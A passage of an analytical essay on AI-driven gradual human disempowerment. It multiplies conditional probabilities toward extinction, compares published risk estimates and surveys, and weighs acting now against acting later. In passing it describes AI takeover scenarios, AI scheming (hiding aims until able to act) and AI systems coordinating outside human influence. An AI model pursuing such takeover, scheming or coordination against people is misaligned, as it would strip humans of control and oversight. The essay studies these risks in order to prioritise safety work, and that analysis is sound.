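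Another reader found this disgusting and said such a world would terribly impoverish human diversity and values. The first reader replied that they were talking about the strict meaning of "human potential".

Even on a strict reading, "fulfilled" seems wrong. A gifted musician who never touches an instrument has potential but doesn't fulfil it. Ord also describes humanity's potential as what it can achieve through the combined actions of "each and every human", which doesn't suggest that one man's plans would be enough. Greaves's examples of existential catastrophes without extinction include permanent rule by an oppressive regime, if it leaves most future people with very poor lives, so a future can be an existential catastrophe even when humans are in charge.

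But the comment does show what follows if all that matters is whether some human is in control. Humanity isn't disenfranchised in Bales's sense if a single human dictator directs civilisation. So humanity would keep its potential under a mass murderer but lose it in a world of eight billion contented people ruled by AI. I doubt many defenders of the argument would accept this ranking.

Defenders could avoid this by saying that humanity keeps its potential only if many people share control. That would help with Davidson's objection that a few owners and rulers would stay in charge, because power concentration could then be an existential catastrophe too. But most people have never had much say in how civilisation develops, so defenders would have to explain how much sharing is enough. Alternatively, they could judge each future by how good it is. Who was in control would then matter only as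 evidence of how good the future would be, and defenders would need to show that AI systems would use it badly.

Neither answer supports predictions of extinction, since the argument is about a future in which people survive. Bales does think disenfranchisement could make extinction more likely. People who want humanity to continue now make many important decisions, and losing their influence would remove a safeguard. But he assumes AI systems that don't care about human flourishing, and even then something would have to kill people.

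## How much weight these routes deserve in risk estimates

Nobody can measure the probability of any of the five endings in advance, but people deciding which AI risks to work on need at least a rough estimate. The missing final step can distort that estimate in either direction. Someone who finds disempowerment likely may assume that extinction is nearly as likely, and someone who can't picture the ending may treat its probability as zero.

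### Three chances multiplied together

Writing the estimate as a product helps to avoid both mistakes:

P(outcome) = P(widespread) × P(total | widespread) × P(outcome | total)

The first factor is the chance that most people lose their influence. The second is the chance that owners and rulers then lose theirs too. The third is the chance that total disempowerment leads to the outcome in question, which might be extinction or something broader. The vertical line means "given that".

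If we assume, for illustration, a 0.5 probability that most people will lose their influence, and probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3 for the two further things that must then go wrong, the probability of extinction by this route is 3%. So a person could think this loss of influence is as likely as not and still think extinction by this route is quite unlikely.

If total disempowerment in itself counts as permanently curtailing humanity's potential, the third factor is 1 and the estimate is 10%. Kulveit and colleagues in effect count it this way, since they treat an "effectively irreversible" loss of human influence as an existential catastrophe in their ICML abstract. If people would eventually regain control in 40% of the worlds with total disempowerment, the estimate would fall to 6%.

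The same values leave a 40% chance of power concentration. If a quarter of the resulting regimes lasted forever and wasted most of the future, they would add another 10 percentage points to the estimate. The estimate is then 3%, 10% or 20%, depending on what it includes, so three people might give these different answers while agreeing about what will happen.

This causes confusion because people in AI often state their estimates as a "p(doom)", or probability of doom. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

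The later factors have to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. A society in which most people have already lost their influence probably has fierce competition and weak institutions, so its rulers may be in more danger than rulers are today. The formula also needs a separate term for collapse from the accumulated damage that Kasirzadeh describes, which could happen while some people still had plenty of influence.

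### What a missing explanation does to the number

The third factor is uncertain when nobody has explained the final step, but it isn't necessarily small. Suppose a reader thinks there is an even chance that some strong mechanism leads from total disempowerment to extinction, and puts the probability of extinction at 55% if the mechanism exists and 5% if it doesn't. The average is 30%, the value used above.

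Finding out which is true would change the overall estimate from 3% to either 5.5% or 0.5%. A convincing account of the final step would therefore be very useful, even though the lack of one doesn't justify an estimate of zero.

The lack of a convincing description of the mechanism is still some evidence that it doesn't exist, if people have looked. Suppose that if it existed, there would be a 60% chance that somebody had described it convincingly by now. Since nobody has, the chance that it exists falls from 50% to about 29%. The third factor then falls to about 0.19, and the probability of extinction to a little under 2%.

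How far the estimate should fall depends on how thorough the search has been. It has been fairly short, and few people have taken part. But they include the people who wrote the paper, and one of them, David Duvenaud, told 80,000 Hours that he didn't have a "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep some small income forever.

Some published guesses bear on the third factor. AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* summarises the views of an anonymous alignment researcher at a major AI company, who gives a 25% chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 and an 85% chance that it causes permanent disempowerment. If every extinction also counts as disempowerment, the chance of extinction given disempowerment is 25/85, or about 29%.

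Ryan Greenblatt has made a similar guess about AI takeover. A commenter on the February 2026 *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* quotes him as saying that a takeover would kill about half of living people in expectation. He puts the chance of human extinction within 300 years of a takeover at around 25%.

Both guesses are close to 0.3, but neither is about a world in which engineers have solved alignment and people lose power anyway, so it is hard to say whether 0.3 is too high or too low for that world. The factor might be lower there because AI systems that try to do what people want would presumably try to keep them alive, although by this stage those systems would already have failed to protect anyone's influence. It might also be higher, because a single AI that had taken over could decide to spare humanity, whereas nobody might be in a position to make that decision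 if thousands of competing systems ran the economy.

### Adding up several vague endings

A defender might reply that it doesn't matter much if each ending is doubtful, because only one has to happen. If four endings each have a 10% chance and are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

The total is much lower if the endings tend to occur in the same worlds.

| How the four endings are related | Chance of at least one |
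|---|---|
| No two can happen in the same world | 40% |
| They are independent | 34% |
| All need a shared condition with a 20% chance, and each then has a 50% chance | 19% |
| They always happen together | 10% |

The third row is probably the best model of gradual disempowerment. Outbidding and industrial heat can kill everyone only if owners and rulers fail to stop them. Loss of control by owners and rulers is therefore mostly a precondition for the other endings, and listing it as another independent ending counts it twice.

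When the endings all depend on a shared condition, adding more of them raises the total very little. The total in the third row can never exceed 20%, however many endings a defender thinks of. If critics completely refuted one of the four endings, the total would fall only from 19% to 17.5%, but if they showed that owners and rulers were half as likely to lose control, it would halve. Both sides therefore have good reason to spend less time on farmland and oceans and more on whether owners and rulers would keep control.

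Giving a round number to every ending that somebody can describe can also inflate the total risk. Twenty vague endings at 10% each would total 88% if they were independent, and an imaginative person could easily list twenty. Each 10% has to come from an argument about that particular ending, and nobody has published one for most of these endings.

### What the published estimates measure

The highest published estimate for a gradual route to extinction is probably Andrew Critch's 50%, from 2024. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, he gave that probability to extinction by industrial dehumanization, in which automated industry gradually displaces people. He gave another 35% to humanity losing control of one of the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) systems and going extinct as a result, which left a 15% chance of survival.

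In his post, Critch thought AGI would most likely arrive before the end of 2029. He put 40 of the 50 percentage points on humanity's fate being settled between 2030 and 2040, and he expected the last people to die between 2040 and 2050.

The 50% estimate reflects more confidence than it seems to, because it all falls within the 65% chance that humanity survives the first danger. If humanity does survive it, the chance of extinction is 50/65, or about 77%. A three-step route has a 77% chance of reaching its end only if its steps average about 92% each. Critch says his forecasts draw on years of AI research and more than a decade of private forecasting practice. That experience might justify confidence about when AGI will arrive, but his evidence that people would then let industry kill them is much weaker.

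Duvenaud's figure is higher still, but it measures something else. In an August 2025 interview, the 80,000 Hours host asked him for separate probabilities for sudden and gradual disempowerment, but he gave a single total of 70% to 80% for "doom" by 2100. He defined doom as a world in which almost everything he values has been destroyed, and said that people might not literally be dead but might, for example, have become poor digital copies that nobody ever runs.

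The host then asked what the number would be if a future full of competing, intelligent beings counted as good, even if Duvenaud didn't find what they did beautiful. He answered 5% or 10%. His expectations about the future were the same in both answers, so the difference comes entirely from whether such a future counts as a loss. He also said that he had only just started to think about whether competition would win in the end, and that nobody should take his answer on that very seriously.

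Another of the paper's authors, writing for Imagining the Digital Future in *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* (2026), considers it possibly "more likely than not" that humanity will be completely disempowered and go extinct. This estimate covers both a sudden event caused by rogue AI and a gradual process, and the author doesn't say how likely each is.

80,000 Hours gives no number in its profile of gradual disempowerment. It is very uncertain how likely the various scenarios are, and finds it hard to separate them from the risk of power-seeking AI and from questions about the moral status of digital minds. It still recommends that more people work on clarifying the issue. The profile seems to summarize the evidence fairly, though it doesn't help much in deciding where to spend money.

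Tom Davidson thinks all humans could lose power even if engineers had solved alignment, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. Applying this ten-to-one ratio to the product above would lower the second factor from 0.2 to about 0.09, and the probability of extinction to about 1.4%. This translation is rough because a coup that has little to do with gradual disempowerment can also concentrate power.

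The participant in the online discussion who gave about 40% to gradual disempowerment, extreme power concentration and the loss of democracy gave 20% to scheming that leads to a direct takeover, or about 10% after precautions. Scheming means that an AI hides its aims until it can act on them. These figures don't show that gradual disempowerment is two to four times as dangerous, because the outcomes counted in the 40% may not all lead to total disempowerment. If only a tenth of the 40% led there, the chance of total disempowerment by these routes would be 4%, well below the chance of a takeover.

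Surveys cover more people but often combine the outcomes. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) collected predictions from 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that half of the respondents answered 5% or more, and criticises the question's framing. A respondent who was thinking of comfortable disempowerment could have given the same 5% answer as one who was thinking of extinction.

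The February 2026 survey has the same difficulty. It asked 59 people, whom the organisers describe as leaders and key thinkers on existential risk and AI safety, for the probability of extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The median answer was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the range was 5% to 95%. But respondents didn't all interpret the question in quite the same way. One put extinction alone below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not be bad. Another didn't count a future as disempowerment if human preferences, after reflection, still had a major influence on it.

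They were also attending a summit on existential risk, so they were unusually likely to think the risk was high. One commenter estimated that the invited group represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Estimates across the wider field vary widely. Another commenter cited an earlier tournament in which the middle 90% of experts and experienced forecasters put the risk of AI extinction by 2100 anywhere from about one in a million to 37%.

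A forecasting question is more precise when it specifies a death toll. In *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel for the probability that AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of people die within five years. The median expert's estimate for such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid.

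These figures leave out much of what the gradual disempowerment account describes. A population that shrank over a century because people had fewer children would not meet the threshold, and neither would a world in which everyone was comfortable but powerless. A catastrophe could also meet the threshold without being existential, since 90% of people could survive.

If AI progress is rapid, the median expert surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute sees a roughly 25% chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will have become authoritarian by 2040. This is evidence about the first factor in the product, though a dictatorship run by humans offers little evidence about the second.

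It would be better to ask about each outcome separately. *Quick polls on AGI doom* asks separately for the probability of disempowerment without mass loss of life, and warns that the overall figure may not be the sum of the others. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2023 project with 11 people sceptical of AI risk and 11 concerned about it. The project considered declines in population and very low well-being as well as extinction, which would show whether the two groups disagreed about the danger or only about its final form.

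### Counting the same catastrophe twice

Adding a probability for gradual disempowerment to one for AI takeover is valid only if no future counts as both. Critch avoids this overlap by including in the 35% any loss of control that leads to extinction through pollution or the spread of machine industry. The 50% covers only extinctions that happen without a loss of control.

Many of the most plausible stories would fall under the first heading. Duvenaud thinks the most likely future is that gradual disempowerment continues for a while, perhaps until machines do much of the military's work, and then either alignment fails or somebody takes power quickly. If alignment failed and everyone then died, Critch's rule would attribute the deaths to loss of control. A coup by a small group of humans would count as power concentration.

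Suppose, for example, that there is a 50% chance that most people lose their influence, and that an AI takeover has a 28% chance if they do and a 12% chance if they don't. The overall chance of a takeover is then 0.5 × 28% + 0.5 × 12%, or 20%. Preventing gradual disempowerment would reduce it to 12%, so gradual disempowerment is responsible for 8 percentage points. Those 8 points are already included in the 20%, so adding them again would overstate the risk as 28%.

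This correction can also raise an estimate. If someone put the risk of takeover at 12% by imagining today's society, with human soldiers and officials who could resist, they should raise that figure to 20% once they account for people's loss of influence, and still count the increase as takeover risk.

Davidson doubts that gradual disempowerment is an important risk in its own right, though he considers it a useful way of looking at power concentration and misalignment. A commenter on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* similarly calls it a problem but "not really an existential threat by itself". If they are right, a table of risks should give gradual disempowerment only a small separate probability, perhaps a percentage point or two.

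Gradual disempowerment would still be important. Speeding and drunk driving contribute to some of the same road deaths, and a country can save lives by reducing either one. Adding up the deaths from each would count some of them twice, but it would still be a mistake to ignore speeding because the police had already recorded those deaths under alcohol. In the example above, preventing gradual disempowerment would lower the risk by 8 percentage points even if its own entry in the table were zero.

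### Acting now or later

Davidson thinks most work on gradual disempowerment can wait. By the time an AI takeover or a coup becomes apparent, it may be too late to respond, because powerful AI systems or people will be pushing to bring it about. But people would have years to watch gradual disempowerment develop. They would understand it far better than anyone does today, and could use powerful AI to help them respond. If everybody was about to lose everything, they would also have an extremely strong reason to act.

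80,000 Hours lists a similar reason for doubt, that advanced AI might solve the problem by default if humanity avoids the other dangers. Both arguments depend on AI systems not sabotaging the response. Davidson acknowledges this but says the gradual account usually assumes milder misalignment.

The main reply is that people would be losing their ability to respond, as in the disempowerment spirals that Douglas and Cotton-Barratt describe. Duvenaud argues that people need better ways to understand events, govern and coordinate before it becomes too obvious that investing in humans is no longer worthwhile, because by then they will have lost much of their real power.

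He describes the problem as a race between improving global coordination and declining human influence. People now have a lot of influence but coordinate badly on a global scale. Later, AI may make coordination much easier, while human influence shrinks. If coordination improves before people lose their influence, they can help decide how the world is run. Otherwise, AI systems may coordinate without them. Even technology for making agreements might not help, because AI systems could find it easier to use than people do.

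The disagreement comes down to how likely people are to keep the ability to act. Suppose work done today has a 10% chance of solving the problem, because nobody understands it very well, and work done in ten years has a 40% chance, but only if people can still carry out the solution. Waiting is then better if there is more than a 25% chance that they can. Davidson would presumably put that chance much higher for owners and rulers. For ordinary citizens it could easily be below 25%, so they might want to act sooner than their leaders do.

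It is possible to pursue more than one of these. Some early work makes a later response more likely to succeed, above all by helping people notice the problem. Several of the paper's authors are developing a Gradual Disempowerment Index, a set of concrete questions to which experts and forecasters could assign probabilities. Good indicators are hard to find. For example, Duvenaud once suggested tracking the rate of sexually transmitted disease, since a sharp fall might mean that people had withdrawn into virtual reality. But it might also mean that medicine had improved, or that people had found wonderful relationships with AI.

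Duvenaud is also working with Alec Radford, one of the creators of OpenAI's GPT models, on language models trained only on old text. Researchers can ask a model trained on text up to 1930 to predict the newspaper headlines of 1940, then check its answers. They could then apply the same forecasting method to a model trained on text up to 2025 and ask it about 2035. The main difficulty so far has been keeping later knowledge out of the old text. Duvenaud hopes that politicians would find it easier to act together, even when action requires sacrifices, if they had forecasts from a neutral source of what would happen otherwise.

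Davidson's strategy is to respond when the problem becomes visible, so it needs tools like these to reveal the problem while people still have the power to act.

Where the next researcher should work depends on the size of each risk, how much attention it already gets, and how hard it is to make progress on. If total disempowerment with aligned AI is a tenth as likely as takeover but gets a hundredth of the attention, an extra researcher could do more good working on disempowerment, provided progress is about equally easy. Duvenaud thinks research on takeover is still massively underfunded, and research on how to keep a whole civilisation aligned with people even more so. But he also says progress on the second problem is much harder. In the example above, the advantage would disappear if progress were ten times harder.

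In the February 2026 survey, 43 of the 59 respondents said that work on takeovers by humans using AI should receive more resources, while overall they leaned slightly towards giving less to work on takeovers by misaligned AI. One commenter complained that widely read memos at the summit had promoted work on human takeovers. An organiser replied that many respondents had probably answered before seeing the memos.

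The co-author who thinks extinction may be more likely than not wants an international ban on developing more powerful AI. Someone who accepted the 3% in the worked example might also support a ban, since 3% of eight billion people is 240 million expected deaths. But a ban would be very costly and hard to enforce, and most of the case for it would rest on the risk of AI takeover, which exists with or without gradual disempowerment.

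Some decisions are easier because the risks overlap. If an army keeps enough human soldiers to block an unlawful order by refusing it, it is harder for a general to stage a coup, for a misaligned AI to seize control, and for a government to ignore its citizens. The first two risks alone could justify the expense of keeping those soldiers, before anyone had worked out whether the third would end in catastrophe.
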